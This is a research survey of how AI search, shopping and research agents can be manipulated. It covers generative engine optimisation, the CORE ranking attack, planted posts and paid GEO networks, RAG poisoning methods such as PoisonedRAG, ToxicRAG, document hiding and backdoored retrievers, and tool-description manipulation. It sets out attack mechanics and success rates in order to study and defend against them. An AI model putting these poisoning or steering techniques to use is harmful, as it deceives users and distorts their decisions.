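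Responding to ratings and prices can also be sensible. Someone who asks for a cheap product presumably wants the agent to take price seriously, and might be happy if it did so more consistently than a person would. There is less reason to respond to the order of search results, because order usually carries little information about quality beyond what the search engine has already inferred, and the agent can often check a product's qualities itself.

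### When the list gets longer

The experiments so far mostly keep the candidate set fixed, but *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) lets it vary. In its simulated market, some AI agents represent customers and others represent businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. A customer's agent searches for businesses, messages some of them, receives proposals and pays for one.

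The benefit to a customer depends on whether the purchase meets every requirement:

utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the business supplies all the requested items and amenities, and 0 otherwise. The researchers set the value at twice the average price of the items. If a meal costs $20 on average, for example, it is worth $40 to the customer. Buying it for $18 from a restaurant with the requested live music gives a utility of $22, while the same meal at a restaurant without music gives −$18. Consumer welfare is the sum of all customers' utilities.

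Agents achieved clearly higher welfare with better search results. When they received the three best-matching businesses for each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible welfare. Welfare was lower when agents had to write their own queries and use an ordinary word-matching search, but the main commercial models still did better than they would have by picking the cheapest business with a suitable menu without knowing its amenities.

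Bansal and colleagues then varied the number of results that the word-matching search returned. In the restaurant market, with 100 customers and 300 businesses, raising the number from three to 100 lowered welfare by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its loss may be smaller at a higher reasoning setting.

For a given query, the top 100 results include the top three, so the best available option can't get worse as the list grows. The extra loss comes from the agent's own mistakes, the second part of the loss described earlier. A longer list is therefore an unreliable way to protect an agent from a search that leaves out good options.

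Bansal and colleagues suggest an explanation that they did not test separately. An agent given more results may contact more businesses that don't suit the customer. Their replies fill its context, and the first proposals to arrive are more likely to be poor. The agent then accepts an early proposal instead of waiting for a better one. The first step of this explanation doesn't fit every model, because most contacted only a small fraction of the businesses however many they received. For models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, the researchers suspect that extra results made it harder to guess which businesses to contact. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted more businesses as the list grew, but its results did not improve.

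Position on the list had little effect on the stronger models. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each of three identical businesses about equally often. GPT-4.1 had shown one of the strongest position biases in ACES, so the bias seems to depend on the task as well as the model. In ACES the agent buys directly from the page, whereas in this market it uses the list only to find businesses to contact, and it can easily contact all three.

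The order in which proposals arrived had a much stronger effect. Agents accepted the first proposal 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and market. The least biased case was GPT-4.1 in the contractor market, which accepted the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time. A business can gain this advantage just by replying faster, whereas publishers and sellers have to work to improve their place in search results. Making the customer's agent wait for every reply before comparing them might reduce the advantage, but it wouldn't help a business that the search never returned.

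## How do publishers and sellers manipulate what AI search finds?

Website owners have long used search engine optimisation (SEO) to try to rank higher in search results. In AI search, an assistant writes one answer from the web pages it retrieves, and marketers call the equivalent practice generative engine optimisation (GEO). *Generative Engine Optimization at Scale* (2026) defines GEO as measuring and improving how AI search engines represent, cite and recommend a brand. It builds on SEO, because the assistants mostly read what companies have already published for ordinary search.

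A page can influence an answer only if the search returns it and the model then uses it, and different techniques help at each step. To get a page retrieved, a publisher can match the wording of likely questions, post on sites that the assistant often cites, or publish many similar pages. To get it used, the publisher can add statistics, quotations or arguments for choosing one product. *From Prompt to Recommendation* reports that the original GEO study (Aggarwal et al., 2024) found that several changes to a page's content could make it more visible in AI answers under controlled conditions.

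Getting a page retrieved seems to matter more, and it is harder to do. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026), which covers 90 days of answers in two markets, found that ChatGPT cited only pages that its own searches had returned, and that being retrieved mattered more than any feature of the page. Pages whose titles and paragraphs matched people's questions did get more citations, but among pages on the same website, the practices that GEO guides commonly recommend made no visible difference. A survey of the field, *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), found that changing text an assistant has already retrieved can change its answer, but found no technique that lastingly makes pages easier to retrieve across different AI search engines.

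### Honest improvement, self-promotion and deception

A restaurant that lists its opening hours and mentions a quiet back room on its website helps an assistant answer a question about quiet restaurants. If it publishes a list of the best restaurants in town with itself at the top, it is promoting itself, and anyone who notices whose website it is can discount the ranking. If it pays someone to post the same list under the name of an invented food magazine, it is deceiving people about who made the recommendation, even if everything the list says about the food is true.

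AI search makes these distinctions harder for users to see. The assistant may simply state that the restaurant is the best in town, based on the restaurant's own list, and show the source only in a small link that few people open.

Researchers, regulators and Google use different standards to decide what content is acceptable. *Beyond the Vacuum* (2026) presents a GEO method whose instructions forbid inventing quotations, sources or numbers, so its standard is whether the content is true. Chinese law requires advertising to be recognisable as advertising. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *GEOHunter* that, under this standard, an unlabelled article promoting a client is covert advertising even if it is accurate. Google judges pages partly by their purpose, so the same page could be acceptable or spam depending on why someone made it.

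### CORE: moving the last product to the top

The best-known laboratory result concerns only the second step. *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents CORE, a method that adds text to a product's listing so that a model ranks the product higher. The researchers tested it on a benchmark of 15 product categories with 200 products each. For every product, they searched Amazon and saved the top ten results. They then added text to the listing in last place, gave all ten listings to a model and asked for its recommendations.

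Without the added text, the last product never reached the models' top five, because the models largely kept Amazon's order. With the most effective kind of text, it came first in 80.3% of trials and reached the top five in 91.4%. The product was already among the retrieved candidates in every trial, so these figures don't measure whether CORE could get a product retrieved. If a search returned a product for one relevant request in 20, and the product came first in 80.3% of those cases, it would be at the top for only about 4% of relevant requests.

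CORE adds three kinds of text: a string of characters chosen by an optimisation program, an argument for ranking the product first, or a similar argument written as a customer review. The strings were much less effective than the other two. For beauty products with GPT-4o, they put the product first in 37% of trials, compared with 82% for arguments and 85% for reviews. The strings are also easy to detect because they look nothing like ordinary language, whereas the reviews scored close to normal product text on a standard measure of fluency.

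The arguments and reviews work so well partly because CORE adds a draft, checks the model's new ranking and revises the draft until the ranking is close to the target. In most of the tests, CORE got this feedback from the same model it was meant to influence, and the nine competing products stayed the same. The one-off rewrites that Allouah and colleagues tested brought much smaller gains on average. A real seller could run a loop like CORE's but wouldn't know which competitors the next customer's search would return.

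A review of a purchase that nobody made is also deceptive. *How to Test Whether Your Product Descriptions Influence AI Shopping Recommendations*, a guide from the researchers' university, the University of Illinois, advises sellers to keep additions truthful and to treat the published rates as the high end of what to expect. The four models tested (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Grok-3) date from 2024 and 2025, so current models may respond differently.

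### An invented concept in live AI search

Tests on live services include the retrieval step. Search Engine Journal's *The AI Slop Loop* describes one in which a BBC journalist published an article on his little-visited personal website. The article ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs and put him first. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and AI Overviews (the summaries above Google's search results) repeated the claim. Claude did not present it as fact. Hardly anyone else had written about the subject, so his page had little competition.

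Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, ran a much larger test on ten AI search platforms. They first recorded which websites the platforms cited, and found that the 20 most cited sites received between 20.5% and 70.8% of a platform's citations. They then tried to open accounts and post on 22 publishing services linked to frequently cited sites, and found low or moderate barriers to both on 15 of them.

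For the main experiment, the team posted 27 articles on nine such services. The articles covered an invented concept, an opinion on a familiar subject and an invented product. Each contained distinctive phrases or numbers so that the researchers could tell when an AI answer had used it. They then questioned all ten platforms for a week.

| Topic | Platforms that cited the posts | Answers citing the posts | Answers repeating a planted detail |
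|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Opinion | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |

The percentages count only answers from the day a platform first cited the posts on that topic. Over the whole week and all three topics, 17.5% of answers cited a post and 7.5% repeated a planted detail.

The invented concept probably did best because a search for its name would return almost nothing else. The opinion had to compete with existing pages. Competition is a less obvious explanation for the invented product's result, since nobody else had written about that product either. But Liu and colleagues asked which product would suit a need and whether to buy it, and pages about real products can help answer those questions. The researchers also think existing coverage matters, but they could not isolate a cause because the topics differed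 in several ways at once.

Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, reported that four English-language tools (Grok, Google AI, Perplexity and ChatGPT) cited the made-up concept but mostly did not cite the other topics. That is right for those four tools, since only Perplexity cited the opinion and none cited the product.

A follow-up experiment suggests that invented topics are easier to promote. The researchers made up ten more, including products, foods and places, and published three posts about each. Nine of the ten topics appeared in at least one platform's answers, and on average about half the platforms cited the posts. Subjects with plenty of existing coverage may be much harder to promote, but the evidence for that comes mainly from one opinion topic.

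The choice of website mattered a great deal. In five comparisons using similar articles about obscure places, the article on a frequently cited site always appeared first. The most successful of the rarely cited sites needed 20 posts to appear, and 40 posts on a self-hosted blog had produced no citation after a week. Deleting the articles didn't fully undo the effect, as Doubao, ByteDance's assistant, was still citing deleted posts about the concept four days later.

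### Paid campaigns

Companies already sell this kind of placement. Liu and colleagues paid one company $14 to promote an invented research topic. The company published 13 posts on five platforms within 28 minutes. An hour later, Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated details that the researchers had made up. This was a single purchase, and an invented topic is easier to promote than a real one.

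Tang and colleagues studied a much larger commercial operation. They ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a Chinese GEO vendor, then linked the accounts that published them to others that had the same clients, identical headlines or closely timed posts. They found 1,985 accounts on three Chinese platforms, with an estimated 466,357 promotional articles. The accounts often looked like news outlets or experts. On Bilibili, the main platform in the study, the median account had only nine followers, so the operators there evidently did not depend on human subscribers.

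The articles were increasingly written as answers to shoppers' questions. On the main Bilibili accounts, the share of articles that ranked or recommended several products, or asked which brand to buy, rose from 16% in 2024 to 57% in 2025. Titles often included the year, the promise of a top-ten list and the words a buyer might type, which could help a search match the article to a question.

All nine assistants in the study, including ChatGPT and Gemini, cited pages that might be connected to the network. Accounts in the network wrote 4.5% of the cited pages. Adding apparent copies on other websites raised the figure to 7.2%, and counting every page that named the relevant client raised it to 20%. The 20% figure is an upper limit because it includes genuine news and reviews.

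In a separate set of questions, the assistants named the network's clients in 52% of answers and leading competitors in 68%. Some of the clients would have appeared without the campaign. ChatGPT named clients in 43% of these answers, although in the earlier test it cited no pages by network accounts and no recognisable copies of their articles. Clients that published more articles were not named more often.

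The case of a bicycle brand is stronger evidence that the articles affected answers. The network had published 1,185 articles naming the brand, many of them describing a hierarchy of "one king and four queens" with the brand as king. Baidu's assistant, Wenxin, repeated this hierarchy in two of three runs, and Gemini repeated it from one of the network's articles. Google's AI Overviews instead named an established rival as king and attributed the brand's title to commercial promotion. Some reputation campaigns also had limited effect. When the researchers asked whether a stock-advice company that was paying for defensive articles was reliable, 19 of 25 answers mentioned its regulatory penalty.

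In March 2026, China's national consumer-rights broadcast showed a GEO service getting major assistants to recommend a fictitious product as the best of its kind within days. A government campaign against AI misuse then named malicious GEO marketing as a target. Rankings became less common on the network's main Bilibili accounts afterwards, falling from 50% of articles in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, while articles built around a buyer's question became more common. The number of accounts posting promotions each month did not fall after the broadcast.

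### Political propaganda

The political evidence is more disputed. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov say in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) that manipulation of AI search is already happening, and cite an October 2025 Wired report about chatbots promoting sanctioned Russian propaganda. But in a 2025 study in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, Alyukov and colleagues attribute chatbots' references to Kremlin disinformation to gaps in the available information rather than manipulation. If few reliable pages cover a subject, a search may return propaganda even if nobody wrote it to influence chatbots.

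The two explanations can overlap, because someone can look for such a gap and fill it, as Liu and colleagues did with their concept. They still call for different responses, because publishing reliable pages would help with a gap whatever its cause, while removing a coordinated network helps only if there is one.

### Google's rules and the problem of enforcing them

Google's spam policy now covers "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". Content that breaks the policy can become ineligible to appear in search results. In Search Engine Land's comparison of the two definitions, the earlier one mentioned deceiving users and manipulating the system into ranking content highly, but not AI responses. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) dates the change to 15 May 2026 and calls it a clarification that adds no new rules.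 Under Google's guide to optimising for its AI features, producing large numbers of pages primarily to manipulate AI responses also counts as spam.

Google can apply this policy fairly directly to a website full of invented rankings. A misleading comment in a popular Reddit discussion is harder to deal with, because Google doesn't moderate Reddit, and demoting the page would also bury the honest comments.

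Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech studied how much damage such a comment could do to deep-research agents, which run many searches and write a long report. Across 176 questions in 11 topic groups, the agents kept retrieving the same pages that ordinary users can add to, so running many searches may not dilute one bad source. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for 11 different questions comparing products.

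The researchers then simulated an attack without posting anything online. For each topic, they took the user-written page that the agent had retrieved most often and added about 13 words to its search summary, recommending an invented business or product. An agent called Co-STORM retrieved the altered page in 60.6% of runs and named the invented option in its report in 50.6% of those, or 30.7% of all runs. Two other agents named the invented option in 37.1% and 21.7% of all runs.

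These rates may not apply to current commercial agents. All three agents tested used GPT-4o-mini, an older and fairly small model, and the team chose its targets from the agents' own search records, which an outsider wouldn't have. Exposure also varies between products. Pages from large sites that host user content made up 12.1% of the sources cited by Gemini Deep Research but 0.4% of those cited by OpenAI's equivalent.

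An agent could refuse to use such sites, but it would lose people's first-hand advice. Blocking them reduced Co-STORM's average from 12.5 pages per question to 10.2, while an automated quality score barely changed, from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. Zhang and colleagues argue, plausibly, that the score misses much of what personal accounts contribute. If so, the harm from blocking these sites is still largely unmeasured.

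Planted comments are difficult to filter out because they can look like ordinary recommendations. They were slightly more fluent than real users' writing, so a filter for strange language would tend to remove genuine comments instead. The manipulation was also hard to spot in the finished reports, since most of their content was unaffected. A language model could screen each user-written page, which the researchers estimated would take about 7% to 11% more model calls, but they did not test how accurate this screening would be.

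After an early draft of the paper appeared, moderators of Reddit communities about medical supplements said people were already attempting such attacks, and the moderators changed their practices. In another simulation, with 460 questions about supplements, a planted recommendation led Co-STORM to suggest a non-existent compound in 10% of its reports.

Large campaigns are easier to detect than single comments. Tang and colleagues recommend that platforms look for accounts that promote several unrelated clients, share headlines or post about the same client on the same day. For example, about half of the network's Bilibili headlines that reappeared on Baidu's publishing platform did so within an hour. A seller who posts one plausible comment from an ordinary account leaves none of these traces.

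## How does retrieval poisoning work?

In retrieval poisoning, an attacker adds or alters catalogue entries so that the retriever returns what the attacker wants. Publishers trying to influence AI search have a similar problem, but they usually have to guess how it ranks pages, while security researchers study retrieval poisoning in more controlled settings. Most of this research concerns documents in RAG systems, where the attacker usually wants the model to give a particular wrong answer. Poisoning a tool catalogue works on similar principles.

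### Two conditions for a planted document

According to *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng et al., 2024), a planted document must both rank in the top-k for the target question and lead the model to the attacker's answer.

Whether a planted document ranks in the top k depends on how the genuine documents score. Suppose the retriever returns five documents, and the five best genuine ones score 0.82, 0.80, 0.77, 0.71 and 0.70. A planted document gets into the candidate set if it scores above 0.70. To fill the whole set, the attacker needs five documents that all score above 0.82. Adding a million documents on other subjects to the corpus changes neither threshold, so a large corpus gives little protection by itself, while several genuine documents that closely match the question give much more.

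Zou and colleagues treat the other condition as met if the model gives the attacker's answer after reading only the planted document. This is a simplification, because genuine documents in the same candidate set may contradict the planted one.

The two conditions can conflict. A document that only repeats the question would rank high but wouldn't contain an answer. PoisonedRAG therefore gives each document two parts. One is a passage of about 30 words, written by a language model, that presents the false answer as fact. The other makes the document rank high. If the attacker knows nothing about the retriever, this part is just the question, since no other text resembles it more closely. An attacker who has a copy of the retriever can use a program to adjust the wording and raise the document's score further.

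Zou and colleagues also tested each part alone. Their questions came from Natural Questions, paired with Wikipedia documents, and MS-MARCO, paired with web documents. They planted five documents per question and the retriever returned five, so the planted documents could in principle fill every place.

| Content of the planted documents | Natural Questions: share of top five | Natural Questions: attack success | MS-MARCO: share of top five | MS-MARCO: attack success |
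|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 100% | 3% | 100% | 2% |
| False answer only | 48% | 69% | 36% | 57% |
| Both | 96% | 97% | 89% | 91% |

On a third set, HotpotQA, passages that gave only the false answer took 99% of the places, and the attack always succeeded. HotpotQA's questions are detailed, so a passage that answers one probably repeats much of its wording anyway.

### The PoisonedRAG result

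PoisonedRAG is the best-known result in this field, but it was tested on an earlier generation of models. Zou and colleagues chose 100 questions from each of three question sets and a wrong answer for each question. They planted five documents per question in collections of 2.7 million, 5.2 million and 8.8 million texts. The attacker couldn't read the collection or query the retriever or the model. An attack counted as successful if the attacker's answer appeared in the model's reply.

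The attack succeeded against Google's PaLM 2 on 97% of questions from Natural Questions, 99% from HotpotQA and 91% from MS-MARCO. Without an attack, the PaLM 2 system answered 70% to 83% of the questions correctly. Across all eight models, which included GPT-4 and Llama 2, the attack's success rate ranged from 88% to 99%. Most of these models were out of date by the time Zou and colleagues presented the work at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025.

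The planted documents took an average of 4.8 of the five retrieval slots on Natural Questions, which is close to top-k domination. The model had almost nothing else to read, so the high success rate reflects the retriever's behavior more than the model's tendency to accept a false document.

### One document instead of five

An attacker who can plant only one document leaves room in the candidate set for genuine ones, which the planted document must then outweigh. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li et al., 2026) limited PoisonedRAG to one document per question and found that it succeeded only 22% to 46% of the time.

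Researchers had already designed attacks for this situation. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) presents CorruptRAG, which describes the true answer as outdated. *One Shot Dominance*, by Chang, Li and colleagues, presents AuthChain, which supports the false answer with invented evidence and an appeal to authority.

ToxicRAG combines these ideas in a story about how the accepted answer changed. The document mentions the old answer, describes invented events that overturned it, and names authorities that supposedly agree on the new one. A genuine document that gives the old answer then seems to support the story, because the story implies that older sources will give that answer. During preparation, the language model that wrote the document also uses it to answer the question, and revises the document if the answer isn't the intended one.

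Lu and colleagues tested the attack on 100 questions per set. They used a language model to judge whether each reply had adopted the attacker's answer and whether the system had given that answer before the attack.

| Question set | Genuine passages searched | ToxicRAG success | PoisonedRAG success with one document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 115–127 | 86–91% | 30–46% |
| HotpotQA | 200 | 74–80% | 22–46% |
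| MS-MARCO | 9,139 | 61–63% | 34–43% |

These collections were tiny compared with those in the PoisonedRAG study. All 100 planted documents went into the same collection, so they made up nearly half of the one for Natural Questions. Lu and colleagues also ran tests with up to 100,000 HotpotQA passages, and ToxicRAG's success varied less with collection size than one version of CorruptRAG's did. But they filled those larger collections with randomly chosen passages, few of which would compete closely with the planted documents for the target questions.

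The results also help separate the effects of retrieval from those of persuasion. On Natural Questions, every attack got at least one planted document into the top five for every question. A planted document ranked first for 90% of questions with PoisonedRAG and 47% with ToxicRAG, yet ToxicRAG succeeded far more often, probably because of what its documents said. On MS-MARCO, planted documents reached the top five for only 66% of questions, and the attack succeeded on 61% to 63%, so retrieval seems to have been the main obstacle. The comparison is rough because the retrieval figures count any planted document, including those written for other questions.

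The four models Lu and colleagues tested were all small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters. A larger model might be less likely to accept a story about a sudden change in who played a part in a 1995 film.

### Hiding a true document

An attacker can also do harm by pushing a genuine document out of the candidate set. *Someone Hid It!* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who can make a small edit to a document, as a Wikipedia contributor or forum commenter can. This attacker doesn't know what users will ask, which retriever the system uses or what else is in the catalogue.

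The attack adds ten tokens to the end of the document. A language model first generates questions that the document might answer. A program then uses the numbers that a stand-in model assigns to words to find tokens that move the document away from those questions. The program also keeps rewording the questions to bring them closer to the document again, so the chosen tokens have to work against a range of wordings. The method can carry over to an unknown retriever because good retrievers all tend to place texts on the same topic close together, so an edit that moves a text away from its topic in one retriever may do the same in others.

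Li and colleagues tested seven retrievers on questions about economics, psychology, biology and robotics. The attack had the largest effect on a retriever based on Qwen1.5. The edits reduced the share of relevant documents that it placed in its top 25 results from 35.8% to 28.5%, and the share in its top 50 from 44.2% to 37.5%. For Qwen3-Embedding, a more recent retriever, the share in the top 50 fell only from 33.3% to 32.9%. Even with the most vulnerable retriever, most documents that a search would have found could still be found.

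Li and colleagues don't report how many places a typical document fell, which matters because many agents read only the first five or ten results. A document that drops from third place to twentieth still counts as found in the top 25, but an agent that reads five results never receives it. The effect on such an agent could be larger or smaller than in these figures.

Li and colleagues also tested two pairs of retrievers and re-rankers. The attack lowered ranking quality by about 3% to 15% in 23 of 24 comparisons and raised it slightly in the other. Adding more than ten tokens made little difference.

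This kind of attack is hard to detect because most defences inspect the documents that the retriever returns, and a hidden document isn't among them. Even someone with a full log of candidate sets wouldn't notice that it was missing unless they knew to look for it.

### When the agent searches repeatedly

An agent that searches several times bases each new query partly on what it has already read. If the first results are useless, the agent lacks evidence and may also search for the wrong thing next. *Backdoor in the Loop* (Xu, Hua and Xiao, 2026) studies an attacker who exploits this by tampering with the retriever, without changing the documents or the agent.

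The attacker publishes an altered retriever, and a developer downloads it to search a trusted collection. The retriever works almost normally unless a question contains a trigger, such as the word "author". In the system the researchers tested, the retriever receives the user's original question along with each new query, so the trigger stays active however the agent rewords its search.

Xu, Hua and Xiao trained three kinds of altered retriever and tested them on two question sets, HotpotQA and TriviaQA. They scored the agent's answers using F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100.

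| Behaviour of the altered retriever | Effect on the length of the search | Fall in F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces useful evidence with barely relevant documents | – | 18.8–30.9 points |
| Keeps returning one chosen document | About one extra round | 22.5–30.1 points |
| Returns documents that encourage more searching | 78–88% more rounds at the strongest setting | 24–29 points |

The chosen document in the second row was an article about Pavia Cathedral. When the trigger was present, this article appeared in the top three results in every round for at least 99.8% of questions. On HotpotQA, the agent searched about three times instead of two and still gave worse answers. The extra searches didn't help because they used the same faulty retriever. The retriever that prolonged searches also made each answer 80% to 126% slower at its strongest setting, so an attacker could use it just to waste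 money.

A developer would have trouble noticing the problem in ordinary tests. With the retriever that withholds evidence from the agent, F1 on questions without the trigger changed by less than two points. The attacker also doesn't need to change the user's question. On 90 questions that already contained the word "author", F1 was 13.9 to 34.7 points lower than with the original retriever.

This attack works only if someone installs the altered retriever. It might also be weaker in a system that sends the retriever only the agent's own queries, because the agent could drop the trigger word when it rewords the question.

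### Believing a false document and being unable to answer

Most success rates measure only how often the model gives the attacker's answer, but an attack can also leave the model unable to answer at all. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2025) call this jamming in *Machine Against the RAG*, which studies "blocker" documents designed to cause it.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web Doesn't Sit Still*, tested whether forged documents deceived or paralysed search agents. They counted an agent as deceived if it used a forged document as valid evidence, and as paralysed if it refused to answer because the forged and genuine documents contradicted each other. An agent counted as correct only if it gave the right answer and the forgery did not affect its reasoning. A language model judged each case from the full record of the agent's reasoning.

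Over several rounds, an AI attacker tried different ways of forging documents, compared the attempts that worked with those that failed, and revised its methods. In some tests, the researchers warned the agent by describing the attacker's current methods in the agent's instructions. The table shows results from the first round on 100 HotpotQA questions. The three outcomes don't always add up to 100% because the judge could also place a reply in other categories.

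| Model | Correct with no attack | Attacked: correct / deceived / paralysed | Attacked after a warning: correct / deceived / paralysed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Turbo | 90% | 28% / 48% / 23% | 36% / 30% / 30% |
| Qwen3-Max | 92% | 20% / 20% / 59% | 22% / 12% / 65% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 88% | 11% / 24% / 65% | 11% / 7% / 82% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 93% | 45% / 8% / 29% | 50% / 1% / 38% |
| GLM-5.1 | 92% | 30% / 12% / 57% | 82% / 3% / 13% |

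In Wang and colleagues' tests, the warning cut the rate at which DeepSeek-V3.2 was deceived from 24% to 7%, which would have looked like a success if they had measured only deception, but the model didn't answer any more questions correctly. It rejected the forgery more often but still didn't accept the genuine documents. GLM-5.1 rejected the forgery, accepted the genuine documents, and recovered most of its accuracy.

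Refusing to answer is usually better than giving a wrong answer, and may be much better for a medical question, but it still gives some attackers what they want. For instance, a company that wants to keep people from learning about a product recall only needs the agent to say that the evidence conflicts.

The same study gives some evidence that older attacks can still work on newer models. AuthChain, an older attack, deceived GLM-5.1 on 28% of HotpotQA questions and 52% of those from MuSiQue, another set that requires several steps of reasoning. A simple attack that swapped names or numbers in genuine documents deceived GLM-5.1 on only 3% to 4% of questions, depending on the question set, and Qwen-Turbo on 24% to 27%.

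These rates leave out much of the difficulty of getting a forged document retrieved, because the test system inserted it straight into the search results and then re-ranked them. On the open web, the attacker would first have to get a page indexed and returned.

### How realistic are these attacks?

How easily an attacker can change what a system searches depends on the source. Anyone can post on many public websites, and posts on well-chosen sites can appear in AI search answers within a week. Zou and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could edit 6.5% of Wikipedia documents. A company's internal files and curated sets of scientific papers are much harder to alter without an insider. This is partly why Xu, Hua and Xiao studied altered retrievers.

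Many attacks also require the attacker to know the question. The survey by Xu and colleagues found that 33 of 64 attack papers assume a known, fixed target. The other 31 deal with questions or records that the attacker doesn't know in advance. PoisonedRAG and ToxicRAG both prepare documents for known questions. An attacker can reasonably anticipate a popular question, such as which phone to buy, but an agent that writes its own queries may never use the wording the attacker prepared for. The attack by Li and colleagues doesn't assume a known question, but its effects were much smaller.

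Ordinary document processing can also disrupt an attack. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared a simple system with one that, like many real systems, cuts documents into chunks and re-ranks the results. The comparison used three question sets and six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1.

| Attack | Success with a retriever only | Success with chunking and re-ranking |
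|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 84–93% | 12–17% |
| The RAG Paradox | 85–94% | 14–24% |
| Joint-GCG | 88–96% | 27–37% |
| CRCP, designed for the full system | 90–96% | 89–96% |

Nie and colleagues explain that chunking can separate the part of a document that matches the question from the part that gives the false answer. Re-rankers then favour chunks that read well and answer the question by themselves. Their attack, CRCP, makes each chunk self-contained and also optimises the text for the re-ranker. When they removed the re-ranker from this optimisation, its success rate with GPT-4o fell from 92% to 56%. The attacker doesn't need the victim's own re-ranker, but the main version of CRCP needs open models of a similar design to optimise the text against.

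Chunking may not explain all of PoisonedRAG's drop in effectiveness. Its original documents contained a question and about 30 words, so they would often fit whole into the larger chunks of 256 or 512 characters that Nie and colleagues used. *Confundo* (2026) found that existing attacks work when documents are short enough to escape this processing but lose much of their effect otherwise. It also warns that a company testing its system with these older attacks could wrongly conclude that the system is safe.

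The success rates need careful interpretation. In the simple system with GPT-4o on Natural Questions, Nie and colleagues report that PoisonedRAG succeeded on 88% of questions, while 33% of replies still contained the correct answer. If both figures cover the same questions, at least a fifth of the replies counted as successful attacks even though they contained the correct answer. A reply that mentions both answers is less harmful than one that confidently gives the wrong one.

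Hybrid search can stop some attacks because a document has to match the query's words as well as its meaning. In *Semantic Chameleon* (2026), an attack optimised for embedding search got its planted documents retrieved together in 38% of tests on a collection of security questions. Adding keyword search cut this to 0%. An attack optimised for both kinds of search succeeded in 20% to 44% of tests. Hybrid search would probably be less effective against PoisonedRAG's simpler method, since a document that repeats the question also contains all its words.

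Whether an attack works also depends on what is in the collection. *Semantic Chameleon* includes a preliminary case study of 156,000 documents from a large network security company. Attacks that ignored the collection's content never worked, while those adapted to it always ranked first or second in the results. An outsider who couldn't read the company's documents would find it much harder to adapt an attack to them.

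## How can attackers hide legitimate tools from an agent?

An entry in a tool catalogue is usually a name and a sentence or two of description. An attacker who poisons the catalogue wants the agent to call a tool. This can do more damage than making the agent believe a false answer, because the agent gives the tool its data and may act on the result. Most published attacks help one tool beat rivals that the agent can still choose, but a newer kind keeps those rivals out of the candidate set.

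### Beating rivals that the agent can see

Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ToolTweak*, studied how a provider could get its tool called more often than equally capable competitors. For each of ten tasks, such as weather forecasting and checking email addresses, they took five real tools and always showed the model all five. In each of ten rounds, an attacking model reworded one tool's name and description, then learned how often the victim model called the tool across 100 queries and used that result in the next attempt. For comparison, the researchers added the same few boasts to a tool's description, such as a claim that many people trust it.

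| Model | Share of calls, no attack | ToolTweak | Fixed boasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 20.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 19.0% | 73.6% | 76.4% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 19.9% | 50.7% | 89.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 18.9% | 48.7% | 56.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 19.9% | 45.9% | 61.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8% | 34.0% | 38.1% |

The ToolTweak figures use each tool's best round, which probably overstates the attack slightly. Even so, the fixed boasts did better on five of the six models. Optimisation helped more when the model first rewrote every description in neutral language. With DeepSeek, the rewriting cut the boasts' share from about 69% to 30% and ToolTweak's from about 82% to 49%. An attacker who knew neither the queries nor the competing tools still reached about 60%, compared with about 80% for one who knew both.

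ToolTweak mixes praise with other changes to the wording. Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, isolated the effect of praise by comparing pairs of otherwise equivalent listings. The praise made no checkable claims, calling a tool "world-class" or "popular with developers", for example. Wang fixed the hypotheses and main analysis before collecting the data. Four kinds of praise together raised a tool's share of picks from 53% to 96% with GPT-5.4-nano and from 47% to 90% with GPT-5.4-mini, two small OpenAI models. In subject areas that Wang had set aside until the analysis was final, the increases were 35 and 31 percentage points. A single superlative was about as effective as a checkable specification, such as the resolution of a weather forecast.

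Praise can also lead an agent to a tool that can't do the job. Neither model ever picked a tool that didn't cover the region or language the task required, however much praise the listing contained. But when a tool's numerical limit was too low for the task, praise raised nano's rate of picking it from 16% to 51%, and mini's from 0% to 21%. When the task involved a 300 MB file, nano picked a tool with a 5 MB limit in 80% of trials with praise and 50% without. Putting the limits in separate fields and removing the sales text raised nano's correct picks from 49% to 88%.

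These results are provisional because two independent raters had not finished checking whether any of the praise contained factual claims. Wang also added the analysis of numerical limits after seeing the data. The main study covers only two small models, but all five models in an earlier, exploratory study preferred sales copy to a neutral description. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the sales copy in 68% of trials and DeepSeek-V3 in 95%.

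In Wang's economic model, providers' shares become equal again if they all add praise, but a provider that stops while the others continue loses traffic. Ordinary competition could therefore fill a catalogue with sales talk even if nobody intends an attack.

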